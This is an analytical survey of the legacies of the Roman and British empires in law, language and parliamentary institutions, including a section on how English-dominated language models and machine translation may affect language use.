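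In the East, Roman legal forms outlived Roman government. In a dissertation on legal documents in Coptic, the late form of Egyptian, Venable finds that these forms were still in use after the Arab conquest, partly because the new rulers had offered no effective substitute. In the West, the *Digest* almost disappeared for centuries. It survived partly by luck, since most of what later Europeans knew of it descends from a single sixth-century manuscript.

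By about 1100, a teacher named Irnerius was lecturing on Justinian's texts at Bologna. Students came from across Europe and took home a set of rules and a method of legal argument. Local custom barely covered complicated sales, loans or partnerships, while Justinian's *Digest* had hundreds of pages on them. Kings and emperors also liked its passages on the power of the ruler. In 1495 the Holy Roman Empire, which covered much of central Europe, set up a high court in which half the judges had to be trained lawyers, and Roman law filled the gaps in local law. Roman armies had never held most of Germany, but its princes, judges and merchants adopted Roman law because they found it useful and because Rome's name still carried prestige.

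Roman law then spread around the world through civil codes. The French code of 1804 mixed Roman rules with French custom and revolutionary reforms. Napoleon's armies imposed it on Belgium, the Rhineland and parts of Italy, and Belgium and the Rhineland kept it after his defeat. Chile enacted a code in 1855 that drew on the French one, and Ecuador and Colombia copied Chile's. Japan, which feared that Western states would never treat it as an equal without Western law, adopted a code inspired largely by German law in 1898. Turkey adopted the Swiss code in 1926. Lawyers call the legal systems of these countries civil-law systems.

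Roman private law spread further and lasted longer without an empire than it had with one. Its adopters were also free to choose which parts to take. They kept the analysis of contracts and property but left out slavery and the father's lifelong power over his children, which were central to Roman society.

Caracalla's edict granting Roman citizenship was still being used in legal argument sixteen centuries later. In *Sovereignty, Territoriality and Universalism in the Aftermath of Caracalla*, Ando describes a French divorce case of 1806 that depended on whether a state could make a foreigner its citizen without his consent. The jurist Philippe-Antoine Merlin replied that it could, as France had done to the inhabitants of conquered Belgium in 1797, and he cited the Roman edict as a precedent.

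### English law in the colonies

England had largely resisted the Roman revival. Its royal courts developed the common law, in which judges build up the rules by deciding cases. How much of it applied in a colony depended on how the Crown had acquired the colony. Settlers on land that English lawyers regarded as empty took with them as much English law as suited their circumstances. In a colony that Britain had conquered or another power had ceded to it, the existing law stayed in force until the new ruler changed it.

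Lord Mansfield, the chief justice of the King's Bench, set out the second rule in *Campbell v Hall* (1774). Britain had captured Grenada from France in 1762, and the king later imposed a duty of 4.5 per cent on its exports. Alexander Campbell, a planter, sued the collector to get his money back. Mansfield agreed that the king could change the laws of a conquered colony without Parliament. But Campbell won, because the king had given up that power before imposing the duty, when he promised Grenada an elected assembly. Mansfield also dismissed as absurd an old doctrine that the laws of non-Christian peoples lapsed on conquest.

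These rules left officials much room to choose. Burset (2020) finds that eighteenth-century observers expected English law to turn almost any territory into a commercial colony like those in North America. They thought that if Britain preserved a territory's existing law, the colony would enrich the empire while its own people stayed poor. The choice of law was partly a choice about what kind of colony to have. Britain first introduced English law in Quebec, but the Quebec Act of 1774 restored French law for property and civil disputes while keeping English criminal law. Britain also left Roman-Dutch law in place at the Cape of Good Hope and in Ceylon, where British judges applied rules that went back to Justinian.

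A colony that Britain classed as settled could in fact have been conquered. Britain treated Australia as settled, although Aboriginal peoples had lived there under their own laws for tens of thousands of years. English law therefore applied from the start, and colonial courts gave Aboriginal laws no effect on land ownership. The High Court of Australia recognised native title only in 1992.

### Codes and personal law in India

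In India, Britain replaced public and commercial law but left family law to religion. In 1772 Warren Hastings, the governor of Bengal, ordered courts to decide cases of marriage, inheritance and caste by the Quran for Muslims and by the Hindu scriptures for Hindus. Judges relied on Muslim and Hindu scholars to interpret these texts until 1864, when the British government abolished the scholars' posts. Judges then worked from translations and their own precedents.

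The result was a new kind of religious law. British judges preferred old texts to the varied customs people followed, and a ruling about one family could bind thousands of others. Ando sees the same process in the Roman provinces, and he quotes the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who saw customary law in colonial courts as a product of the colonial period. Rome and Britain both changed local law by trying to apply it in courts that needed fixed rules.

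Britain was bolder outside family matters. Macaulay led a commission that drafted a criminal code by 1837. The government of India enacted the Indian Penal Code in 1860, after the rebellion of 1857, and it took effect in 1862. Codes of civil and criminal procedure came at about the same time, and laws on contract and evidence followed in 1872. It was easier to impose such a reform on Indians than on the English, who have never had a complete criminal code. Independent India, Pakistan and Bangladesh all kept the penal code. They also kept separate family laws for different religions, which still apply in most of India.

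The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, which Parliament gave its modern form in 1833, heard final appeals from most of the empire. It applied English, Hindu, Muslim, French or Roman-Dutch law depending on where a case came from. Few litigants could afford to appeal to it, but colonial judges knew that it might overrule them. India ended these appeals in 1949, and Australia ended the last of its own in 1986.

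Some independent countries, including Mauritius and Trinidad and Tobago, still send final appeals to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London. In *Pratt and Morgan* (1993), it ruled that Jamaica could not hang two men who had spent some fourteen years on death row. Caribbean governments resented the decision, which strengthened the case for a regional court. They opened one in 2005, and several of them now use it instead of the Privy Council. This part of the British system survives because weak states that are free to leave have chosen to keep it.

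### Section 377

Section 377 of the Indian Penal Code, which descended from an English statute of 1533, punished "carnal intercourse against the order of nature" with up to life in prison. Hindu legal texts had prescribed penances or fines for sex between men, and Muslim jurists disagreed about the punishment, but no single statute had covered the whole of India before the Code.

Colonial officials found the Indian Penal Code convenient to copy, and used it for the Straits Settlements, which included Singapore, in 1871 and for Ceylon in 1883. The wording of its section 377 also passed into the criminal code of Queensland, in Australia, and from there into codes for Nigeria and East Africa. In a 2014 statistical study, the political scientists Enze Han and Joseph O'Mahoney found that former British colonies were much more likely to have laws against homosexual conduct than former colonies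 of other European powers.

England and Wales stopped punishing private sex between men over 21 in 1967. By then most of the colonies were independent, and many kept the law that Britain had abandoned. In the early 2000s India's Home Ministry defended section 377 in the Delhi High Court, saying it reflected Indian society's values. Singapore's government repealed its version in 2007 but kept a related offence from 1938 because, it said, most Singaporeans were conservative. In Uganda, the sponsor of a 2009 bill to increase the penalties said it would protect "the cherished culture of the people of Uganda". Uganda passed a law in 2023 that allows the death penalty in some cases.

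Courts and legislatures elsewhere have ended the transplanted ban. In 2018, 71 years after independence, India's Supreme Court ruled that the state could not punish consenting adults under section 377. Singapore repealed its remaining offence in 2022.

Britain clearly spread its sodomy law, which gave later governments a criminal offence to use. The evidence is weaker that Britain also planted a prejudice that its former subjects mistook for their own tradition. The Pew Research Center found in 2013 that 96 per cent of Ugandans thought society should not accept homosexuality. The figure was the same in Senegal, a former colony of France, which had dropped its own sodomy law in 1791. Christianity, Islam and local politics must explain much of the hostility.

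### Legal origins and the transplant effect

Economists have tried to measure whether it matters which legal system a country received. *Law and Finance* (La Porta and colleagues, 1998) scored 49 countries from 0 to 6 on their protection of shareholders. Common-law countries averaged 4.0 and countries with French-style civil law 2.3. Where investors had less protection, a few owners tended to hold more of each company. In the largest firms, the top three shareholders held an average of 54 per cent in French-law countries and 43 per cent in common-law countries. To explain the difference, La Porta and colleagues proposed that English law gave private property more protection against the state, according to a summary in Kyushu University's *Publication & Articles 2011* (2011).

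Part of this result came from mistakes in the scoring. Holger Spamann (2010) rechecked the laws of 46 of the countries and corrected the scores of 33. The correlation between his scores and the original ones was only 0.53, and the advantage of common-law countries disappeared. La Porta and colleagues have found differences on other measures, such as the regulation of labour and the formality of courts, so his correction does not settle the whole dispute.

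The history behind the theory is also doubtful. Some economists traced the contrast between England and France to medieval decisions about how far the Crown should control justice. Klerman and Mahoney (2007), in *Legal Origin?*, reply that justice was more centralised in England than in France until the French Revolution, and that the two systems diverged through political choices between the mid-seventeenth and early nineteenth centuries. The English law that settlers took to Virginia in 1607 therefore lacked some of the features that economists credit, such as secure tenure for judges, which Parliament granted only in 1701.

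Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard (2003) studied how countries had received their law instead of where it came from. For 49 countries, they combined five ratings, such as the efficiency of the courts and the risk that the state would seize property, into one measure of how well law worked in practice. They called a country that took its law from abroad a receptive transplant if it had adapted the law to its own conditions or its people already knew the basic principles, and an unreceptive transplant if neither was true. Unreceptive transplants had markedly less effective legal systems, and this "transplant effect" was stronger and more consistent than the effect of legal family.

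To adapt foreign law, Japan's government shelved a French adviser's draft code and spent years revising it with Japanese jurists, who kept much of the traditional family law. But classifying countries as receptive depends on judgement. Settler colonies such as Australia count as receptive because the settlers brought their law with them, and these countries are also rich for reasons that have little to do with familiarity with the common law.

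British colonies usually received the common law together with British schools, trade and officials, so all such comparisons struggle to separate the effects of law from those of other colonial policies. *Legal Origin or Colonial History* (Klerman, Mahoney and colleagues, 2011) used the exceptions to try to do so. Some territories under British rule, such as Mauritius, had civil or mixed law, and French-style law also reached the colonies of Spain, Portugal, Belgium and the Netherlands. Mauritius should resemble former French colonies if legal family mattered most, and other former British colonies if colonial policy did. The evidence favoured colonial policies other than law as the explanation for differences in economic growth, but the results for other outcomes were mixed. The exceptions are few and many of them are small, so a handful of unusual countries could sway the results.

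Daniel Oto-Peralías and Diego Romero-Ávila (2014) found a reason why the common law might look better than it is. Britain established it most thoroughly in thinly populated places with temperate climates, where many British people settled. Former British colonies with denser populations before colonisation or higher death rates among settlers tend to have worse legal outcomes today. They found no such pattern for French law. Where the local population had been dense or disease had killed many settlers, the common law generally produced no better results than the French system, partly because indirect rule limited the common law to a small part of the population.

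Chang, Chilton and colleagues (2024), in *Colonial Experiences and Contemporary Laws*, compared the substance of present-day laws between pairs of countries. Pairs with the same former coloniser have more similar laws than other pairs, and this effect is about twice as large as that of sharing a legal family. The comparison covers only the content of the laws, so it measures how widely colonial law spread but not how deeply it took hold.

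## Language: Latin, English and the effect of language models

Rome let most of its subjects keep their own law and never ordered them all to speak Latin. But by the end of Roman rule, Latin had joined or replaced the local languages in most of the western provinces, from Britain to the Balkans and across North Africa as far as Cyrenaica, in eastern Libya. Further east, people kept using Greek. A new language usually changes daily life more than a new law does, because it changes how parents talk to their children. People in Spain, France and Italy still speak languages descended from Latin, about fifteen centuries after the western empire fell.

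### Why the West took up Latin and the East kept Greek

Mullen (2023), in *Social Dimensions of Latinization*, reports a consensus that Rome had no empire-wide policy of imposing Latin, at least until Diocletian came to power in 284. Officials did control the form of documents, and Roman citizens long had to write their wills in Latin. A few Roman leaders also educated the sons of local chiefs, as Agricola did in Britain. Some scholars argue that Rome had no general policy because it lacked the means to enforce one. Mullen doubts this, because a state that could count and tax its subjects could arguably have tried.

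Mullen led LatinNow, a research project that mapped inscriptions and writing tools across Rome's north-western provinces. *'They Are Not Far from Being All Romans'* (McDonald, 2025) reviews the three books the project produced in 2023 and 2024 and puts the project's database at 190,000 records. These records show only what people wrote, so historians have to infer what they spoke. A village where everyone spoke Gaulish but nobody wrote it may leave only Latin texts, or none at all.

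The Spanish historian Francisco Beltrán Lloris attributes the difference between East and West to the languages Rome found there. Greek and Aramaic already connected eastern peoples who spoke different languages at home, and both had long literary traditions. A Syrian merchant who knew Greek could do business in Egypt and petition a Roman governor, so he had little need for Latin. The West had no comparable common language. Roman attitudes probably increased the difference. Educated Romans studied Greek and wrote of "both languages", meaning Greek and Latin, but took little interest in most others.

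Mullen finds the argument attractive but hard to prove. Etruscan and Iberian seem to have connected different communities too, and both had prestige, yet Latin replaced them quickly. She suggests Latin may have spread more slowly where people had no long tradition of writing their own language, as in Britain and parts of Gaul. If so, a written tradition sped up the loss of local languages in the West but helped protect Greek in the East. The most likely reason is that Roman officials could read Greek.

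### Soldiers, courts, churches and traders

Many scholars have credited the army with most of the spread of Latin. *The ghost of Vulgar Latin* finds this idea in the work of Celso Cittadini (1533–1627) and Pierre-Nicolas Bonamy (1694–1770) and argues that data on where Rome stationed its troops support it. The army kept formal records in Latin, and its recruits came from peoples who spoke dozens of languages.

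Michael Speidel, a historian of the Roman army, replies in one of the LatinNow books that there were too few soldiers. The army discharged a few thousand veterans a year, in an empire of 70 to 100 million people. Even if 5,000 men retired every year and each lived for another twenty years, about 100,000 veterans would have been alive at any time, or little more than one person in a thousand. Speidel also compares gravestones from Thrace, Judaea and Syria Palaestina, where serving soldiers have Latin epitaphs but veterans have Greek ones. This suggests that the veterans went back to the language of their neighbours.

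Marietta Horster, in the response that closes the same book, answers that numbers are not decisive when an institution has power. A farmer who wanted to sell grain to a fort had a reason to learn some Latin even if he rarely met a veteran. Mullen agrees, and adds that Speidel gives too little weight to soldiers' families, their letters home and the civilians living around the forts.

Local evidence on whether the army spread literacy is mixed. The Batavians of the Rhine delta sent unusually many men to the army, perhaps one or two from every family, and archaeologists have found far more seal boxes on their farms than in neighbouring districts. Many scholars have thought that these small metal cases protected letters, which would mean that soldiers and veterans had brought writing into the countryside, but the boxes may mainly have sealed bags of money. Around Hadrian's Wall, the garrison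 seems to have had very little effect on rural literacy. Mullen links such differences to the army's role in each region, since people it had come to repress had less reason to imitate it.

Speidel's gravestones come from provinces where Greek was already the common language, so they reveal little about Gaul or Batavia, where no common language like Greek competed with a returning soldier's Latin. His numbers still make it unlikely that veterans alone spread Latin through the West, but they don't show how much the army spread it as the largest employer and customer on the frontier.

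Elizabeth Meyer argues that law gave non-citizens little reason to learn Latin, because they could get what limited legal protection they had without it. She thinks ordinary people had a stronger reason to learn it if they wanted to write curses and prayers for justice, like those on the tablets from Bath and Uley. McDonald doubts that this was a main cause. Several lead tablets from Gaul carry Gaulish texts that may be curses, and if they are, people there could appeal to the gods in their own language. Jonathan Conant, who studies late Roman North Africa, counts access to law among the main reasons for learning Latin there. Most free people were citizens by then, so Meyer and Conant may be describing different periods.

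Christianity came too late to explain most of the spread of Latin. Robert Wiśniewski finds no evidence of a Latin-speaking Christian in Rome before the last quarter of the second century. The early Church there used Greek, and in the western provinces Christianity mostly spread among people who already knew Latin. Christianity probably did more to keep Latin in use than to spread it. David Stifter and Nora White argue that the Church sustained Latin in Britain, while in Ireland Christianity arrived before the language did.

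Most contributors to the LatinNow books favour trade as the explanation for Latin's spread. In *Latin, literacy, and the Roman economy*, Wilson argues that a shared language lowered the costs of doing business, and that merchants preferred learning it to hiring interpreters. Miners and potters took Latin with them when they moved. At La Graufesenque, in southern Gaul, potters kept their kiln records in a mixture of Latin and Gaulish but stamped their export wares only in Latin. Wilson also stresses slavery, since owners sold slaves far from anyone who shared their first language, and the slaves had to learn Latin to survive.

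Traders and slaves also moved around the East, but Latin did not become the common language there. Commerce rewarded people for learning the most useful common language, which was Greek in Antioch and Latin in Lyon. Violence also helped Latin spread. Noemí Moncunill points out that conquest killed, enslaved and displaced speakers of Spain's local languages. McDonald warns that accounts based on personal choice can make Roman power seem distant.

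### What survived

Basque survived Roman rule in the western Pyrenees. British Celtic also survived it and developed into Welsh, Cornish and Breton. Ireland, where Irish was spoken, was never under Roman rule. Berber languages lasted in North Africa, and an ancestor of Albanian lasted in the Balkans. Aramaic and Egyptian remained in use alongside Greek in the East.

Many of the languages that disappeared did so slowly. People probably still spoke Gaulish in remote areas in the fifth century, some five hundred years after Caesar's conquest. Mullen and Willi (2024), in *Latinization, Local Languages, and Literacies in the Roman West*, think that some communities away from the Mediterranean kept their own languages, either alongside Latin or without it. In western Spain and Portugal, people wrote religious texts in Lusitanian with an opening line in Latin. A review of the book in the *Bryn Mawr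 Classical Review* (2026) praises its regional detail but advises caution about its statistics. For example, archaeologists have recorded writing tools much more fully in Britain than in Gaul or Spain, so a map of finds partly shows where people have looked.

Latin died out as a spoken language in Britain after Roman rule ended, and Arabic and Berber eventually replaced it in North Africa. Where it survived, it split into Spanish, French, Italian and the other Romance languages. *Latin and English as world languages* (2004) treats such change as inevitable and neither good nor bad in itself.

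### English in the British Empire

Britain had a narrow language policy in India. From 1813 Parliament required the East India Company to set aside at least 100,000 rupees a year for learning, and officials argued for two decades about how to use the money. One side wanted to support scholarship in Sanskrit, Arabic and Persian, while the other wanted to teach European knowledge in English.

Macaulay, who had just joined the governor-general's council, argued the second case in his Minute on education of February 1835. He admitted that he knew neither Sanskrit nor Arabic, but claimed that one shelf of a good European library was worth the entire literature of India and Arabia. More convincingly, he pointed out that the government had to pay students to learn Arabic and Sanskrit, while others were paying to learn English. Lord Bentinck, the governor-general, adopted the policy in March.

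Macaulay proposed to teach English to only a small class of interpreters, because he thought the government could not afford to teach everyone. He hoped they would be "English in taste, in opinions, in morals, and in intellect", and that they would enrich the Indian languages with Western terms and pass the new knowledge on. From 1844 the government also favoured Indians with an English education for its own jobs.

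Some Indians had wanted to learn English before Macaulay arrived. Wealthy Hindus in Calcutta opened a college in 1817 that taught it, and in 1823 the reformer Rammohun Roy protested against a government plan for a Sanskrit college because he wanted Western science taught instead. Macaulay's Minute therefore redirected public money towards a kind of education that an urban elite was already paying for.

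Few others had the chance to learn English. In 1921, after more than eight decades of the policy, fewer than one Indian in a hundred could read and write it. In British Africa, missionaries ran most of the schools and commonly taught the first years in an African language, a practice the Colonial Office endorsed in 1925. Many officials feared that Africans with an English education would demand posts and political rights, as Indian graduates had done.

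### Why English grew after independence

English spread much further after the British left. India's 2011 census counted about 129 million people who spoke it as a first, second or third language, more than a tenth of the population. New governments built schools on a scale Britain never attempted, and many of them taught English.

English was also less divisive than the local alternatives. India's constitution of 1950 provided for Hindi to replace English in central government after fifteen years. As the date approached in 1965, protesters in Madras, where most people spoke Tamil, rioted and several burned themselves to death. Dozens died in the unrest. In 1967 Parliament guaranteed that English could continue to be used. Nigeria kept English partly because choosing Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo would have favoured one region over the others.

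American wealth, science and entertainment gave people more reasons to learn English, including in countries Britain had never ruled. Rwanda, a former Belgian territory, decided in 2008 to replace French with English in its schools. The government cited trade with neighbouring countries, but it was also quarrelling with France, and many of its leaders had grown up in English-speaking Uganda.

Robert Phillipson's *Linguistic Imperialism* (1992) attributes the spread of English to unequal power. Britain and the United States funded English teaching abroad through bodies such as the British Council, and their experts advised new governments to start teaching English early and to prefer native speakers as teachers. Phillipson argues that this advice benefited the countries that exported teachers and textbooks, while taking money and status from local languages. *Comparing English in the Contemporary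 World and Latin in the Roman Empire* extends the discussion to Rome and asks whether linguistic imperialism is new.

Other scholars give more weight to the choices of the people who adopted English. Joseph Bisong (1995) replied to Phillipson that Nigerians had chosen English for practical reasons and went on using their own languages. Janina Brutt-Griffler's *World English* (2002) uses colonial records to show that officials often restricted English while Africans and Asians demanded more of it. This evidence weakens any claim that Britain forced English on the mass of its subjects, but it does less to weaken Phillipson's claim about what happened later. Paying for an English-language school is a sensible choice for parents in Lagos partly because courts, universities and employers inherited English from the colonial state and kept it.

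### Why a leading language keeps gaining

The Dutch sociologist Abram de Swaan offered a way to measure this pressure in *Words of the World* (2001). He gives each language a Q-value, which estimates how useful it is for communication within a group of connected languages. The Q-value is the share of all people who speak the language, multiplied by the share of multilingual people who know it:

Q = (speakers ÷ all people) × (multilingual speakers who know it ÷ all multilingual speakers)

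The second share matters because a language that many bilinguals know can also connect its speakers indirectly with other groups.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 40 grow up speaking language A, 35 B and 25 C. Ten are bilingual. Five native speakers of B and three of C have learned A, and two native speakers of C have learned B. A therefore has 48 speakers, including eight of the ten bilinguals, so its Q-value is 0.48 × 0.8, or about 0.38. The Q-value of B is 0.37 × 0.7, or about 0.26.

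If ten more C speakers now learn a second language, they will choose A because it has the higher value. A then has 58 speakers, and 18 of the 20 bilinguals know it, so its Q-value rises to 0.52. B still has 37 speakers, but only 7 of the 20 bilinguals know it, so its value falls to about 0.13. A's value has gone from about one and a half times B's to four times. This happens without anyone forgetting B or being forced to drop it, and it gives the next learner an even stronger reason to choose A.

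The model explains why a lead grows but not how a language first gains one. Latin and English gained theirs largely through conquest and trade. The model also leaves out the effort of learning a language and people's attachment to their own. In the example, C's value rises from about 0.13 to 0.19 because most of the bilinguals speak it, so people can learn a common language without abandoning their first. Whether families abandon it depends on other things, such as which language their children's schools and employers use.

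Greek in the Roman East fits the model well. Most people there who knew a second language probably knew Greek, so a new learner gained more from Greek than from Latin. English now has the same advantage, unless language models change what a learner gains from it.

### How language models may strengthen English

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from huge collections of text, much of it in English. English made up about 93 per cent of the words in the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). It is the main language of a little under half of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. Hindi, with around 600 million speakers, is the main language of about 0.2 per cent of those pages.

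Models have generally performed better in English as a result. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 correctly answered 85.5 per cent of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects in English, but 62 per cent in Telugu, a language with more than 80 million speakers. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 91 per cent in Spanish and 81 per cent in Yoruba on a version of the same test.

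The gap has clearly narrowed for widely spoken languages, though the two results are not strictly comparable. The 2023 test used machine-translated questions, and translation errors may have lowered the scores, while professional translators prepared the later version. Stronger models have also appeared since GPT-5. But a multiple-choice exam written in the United States does not show how well a model drafts a Yoruba contract, and developers rarely test models in most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

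Price has been another disadvantage. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and companies usually charge by the token. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues (2023) found that the same passage could need up to fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another. Developers can reduce this gap. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it said that its new method of dividing text cut the number of tokens in a sample of Telugu by a factor of 3.5.

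Models may also change how people write in English. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own countries. Each participant wrote four short texts in English, one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking a manager for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive short suggestions from GPT-4o, which they could accept with a single key.

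Agarwal and colleagues then used software to score how similar the essays were in meaning and wording. The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. To find out which group's writing had changed more, they compared essays written with suggestions to essays written without them in the other country. Suggestions shifted Indian writing towards unaided American writing more than they shifted American writing towards unaided Indian writing, though both effects were small.

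A program trained to guess the writer's country was right 90.6 per cent of the time without suggestions and 83.5 per cent with them. For the leave requests alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Those emails contained few references to national food or festivals, so the suggestions apparently changed style as well as subject matter. Grammar correction does not explain the effect, because errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

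Some details also became more generic. Indians who wrote unaided about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while those given the model's suggestions tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi. Three Indians chose sushi when given suggestions, compared with none who wrote unaided.

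The evidence for a lasting change is thin. The statistical test for similarity treated nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote the essays, so it overstates how certain the result is. The experiment did not test whether people kept the new style once the suggestions stopped. The model also began to offer Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context, and newer systems that know more about their users might do this sooner. Everyone in the experiment wrote in English, so it shows Indian English moving closer to American English but not people giving up Hindi or Tamil for English. If the effect lasts, it could slow the kind of regional drift that turned Latin into the Romance languages.

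### National-language models

Several governments have responded by supporting models for their own languages. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes efforts in India, Singapore and South Korea. Singapore's SEA-LION is a family of models for the languages of South-East Asia, and supporters have claimed it does better than leading commercial models in Indonesian languages. Such leads may not last, because the large companies keep improving their models and can train on more data of every kind.

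Korean interest is also partly political, and grew after GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islands, which South Korea controls, as a dispute with Japan. Yew and colleagues cite warnings that national models can hide continued dependence on American companies. Several versions of SEA-LION, for example, are adapted from models by Google, Meta or the Chinese company Alibaba. Adapting a foreign model costs far less than building one and can still serve speakers of Javanese or Thai well. But the company that trained the original chose most of what the model learned, and can decide whether to release the next version.

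### What cheap translation may do to English

Machine translation could weaken English by making it less necessary. The linguist Nicholas Ostler argued in *The Last Lingua Franca* (2010) that English would have no successor as a world language, because technology would let people use their own languages. In de Swaan's model, an Indonesian engineer learns English partly to communicate with people who do not speak Indonesian. If her phone can translate for her, she gains less by learning it.

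Machine translation has already affected jobs. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared local labour markets in the United States after Google released its Translate app in 2010. Employment of translators declined where people used the app more, and better machine translation also reduced employers' demand for foreign-language skills in general. The fuller paper by Llanos-Paredes and Frey covers 695 local markets and supports the result for translators using an instrumental variable, a statistical method that tries to isolate the app's effect from other differences between places.

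The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that growth in the number of translators and interpreters slowed sharply around 2010, and that their pay began to fall relative to the average at about the same time. Their number has dropped more recently, as AI translation has improved. Early machine translation did this damage despite its faults. *Not lost in translation*, an OECD paper based on job advertisements from 2015 to 2019, still describes the technology as low in accuracy and quality.

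However, these studies provide little evidence on whether English will lose learners. In the United States, a foreign language usually means a language other than English, such as Spanish or Chinese. If American employers stop looking for Spanish speakers, English speakers have one less reason to learn Spanish, but a Mexican may still need English to get a job in Texas. A better test would be to track enrolment in English courses, or the pay premium for English, in countries such as Brazil and Indonesia as machine translation improves.

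English has uses that translation does not easily replace. In many countries it marks a good education, and universities and employers use it to select people. Friends and colleagues may prefer to talk without a device between them. Translation systems have also often translated between smaller languages by way of English, because they had little text that paired the two directly. An Estonian speaker and a Vietnamese speaker could then communicate without learning English, but English would still shape the translations they received.

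Machine translation could change the position of a dominant state more than that of its language. A government with reliable translation could address its subjects directly in Bengali or Tamil, without the interpreters Macaulay wanted. It would also lose one way of spreading its culture, because Macaulay expected years of English schooling to change what those interpreters read and admired.

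## Parliaments and elections in the British Empire and after it

Macaulay told the House of Commons in 1833 that Indians educated in European ideas might one day demand European institutions, and that the day they did would be the proudest in English history. In the same speech he ruled out representative government for India in his own time, although British settlers elsewhere had been electing assemblies for two centuries.

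### Settler parliaments

Virginia's first assembly met in 1619 and Barbados's in 1639. By 1760 all thirteen colonies that later formed the United States had an elected lower house, which approved local taxes. Most voters were white men with property. The political scientists Alexander Lee and Jack Paine explain in *Colonial Origins of Democracy and Dictatorship* (2024) why settlers could win representation when other subjects could not. Settlers had stronger lobbies, could cripple a colony's economy by refusing to take part in it, and sometimes might revolt.

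In Canada, elected assemblies gained control over who governed. Voters in Upper and Lower Canada, now the southern parts of Ontario and Quebec, each elected an assembly, but the governor chose his own advisers and could keep them even if the assembly objected. Rebels took up arms in both colonies in 1837. London sent Lord Durham to investigate, and his 1839 report recommended what historians call responsible government, in which the governor would appoint ministers who had a majority in the assembly and replace them when they lost it. London would keep control of the constitution, foreign relations, external trade and public land. Durham also wanted to merge the two colonies so that English speakers would outnumber the French, whom he described as a people with no history and no literature.

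Britain merged Upper and Lower Canada in 1841 but resisted responsible government there until 1848. New Zealand and most of the Australian colonies had it by the end of the 1850s. Some colonies then reformed their elections before Britain did. Victoria and South Australia introduced the secret ballot in 1856, sixteen years before Britain, and New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when no woman could vote for the British Parliament.

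Responsible government also gave settlers more power over the indigenous peoples whose land they wanted. Australia's 1902 franchise law gave most women the vote but denied it to most Aboriginal people. South Africa's 1910 constitution let only white men sit in parliament. Jamaica's planter-dominated assembly voted to abolish itself after a rebellion in 1865, partly because its members feared that black voters would take it over.

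The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Polyarchy* (1971) that democracy is safer where a small elite first learns to compete for office peacefully and everyone else gains the vote later. Canada and Australia fit this sequence fairly well. In South Africa, however, white politicians used their parliament to take away the few votes that black people had, and the first election open to all adults was not held until 1994.

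### Councils for everyone else

In most other colonies the governor made laws with a council whose members he largely nominated. India had such a council, and from 1861 the viceroy could nominate Indians to it. An act of 1892 let local bodies propose some members. In 1909 Britain allowed direct elections for some seats, with separate constituencies for Muslims. But John Morley, the minister responsible, had told the House of Lords that he would have nothing to do with the reforms if they led to a parliamentary system in India.

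Britain went further in 1919, after a war in which more than a million Indians had served overseas. Elected Indian ministers took charge of education, health and some other provincial business, while the governors kept the police and most of the money. The Government of India Act of 1935 put elected ministers in charge of nearly all provincial affairs. About 30 million people, roughly one adult in six, could then vote. The viceroy still controlled defence and foreign policy, and a governor could take over his province in an emergency.

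Britain was only partly democratic for much of this time. In 1909 about six in ten British men and no women could vote. But by 1928 all British adults could vote on equal terms, so the gap between Britain and its colonies was widening when it passed the act of 1935. Exceptions included Ceylon, which held an election under universal suffrage in 1931, and Jamaica, which did so in 1944.

Elsewhere, nationalists often had to press Britain to move faster. After riots in the Gold Coast in 1948, Britain asked a committee of Africans to propose a new constitution. Kwame Nkrumah thought the result gave Africans too little power, led a campaign of strikes and boycotts against it, and went to prison. His party won the election of 1951 while he was still there. The governor released him to lead the government, and the Gold Coast became independent as Ghana in 1957.

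Owen (2019), in *Democratisation and the British Empire*, argues that anti-colonialism fostered its own democratic virtues, above all those of protest, which the British system had left underdeveloped. This makes it harder to credit Britain with its colonies' democracy. For example, Nkrumah's supporters learned to contest elections under British rules, but their skill in organising a boycott came from opposing British rule.

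### Constitutions for the handover

Most colonies became independent under some version of the Westminster model, in which a prime minister and cabinet sit in an elected parliament and must keep its support, and the head of state has mainly ceremonial powers. Usually each district elects one member, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Colonial Office lawyers and local politicians settled many of these constitutions at conferences in London, often within a year or two of independence. In Kenya, Africans first elected members of the colonial legislature in 1957, on a restricted franchise. All adults could vote for the first time in 1963, the year Kenya became independent.

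A constitution could copy Britain's political offices more easily than its political habits. British governments leave office after defeat largely because politicians and officials expect them to. In many new states, the party that had led the independence movement held a huge majority, which under the Westminster model gave it control of both parliament and the executive. Kenya's government removed the constitution's protections for the regions within about a year of independence. Ghana became a one-party state in 1964, and soldiers overthrew Nigeria's elected government in 1966. But Barbados and Botswana, which became independent in 1966, have held regular competitive elections since.

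### How long the British advantage lasted

Experience with elections and representative bodies before independence seems to have helped colonies become democratic. Wilkinson and Onorato, in *Colonial Democratic Legacies*, compare colonies within each empire as well as between empires, and find that experience of elections was a good predictor of later democracy, even though those elections often fell far short of full democracy. *Late colonial antecedents of modern democracy* uses the *Statesman's Yearbook*, an annual guide to the world's governments, to identify the institutions colonies had just after the Second World War. Colonies that had representative bodies late in colonial rule were more likely to become and remain democratic. Neither the size of the European population nor the presence of higher education made a noticeable difference.

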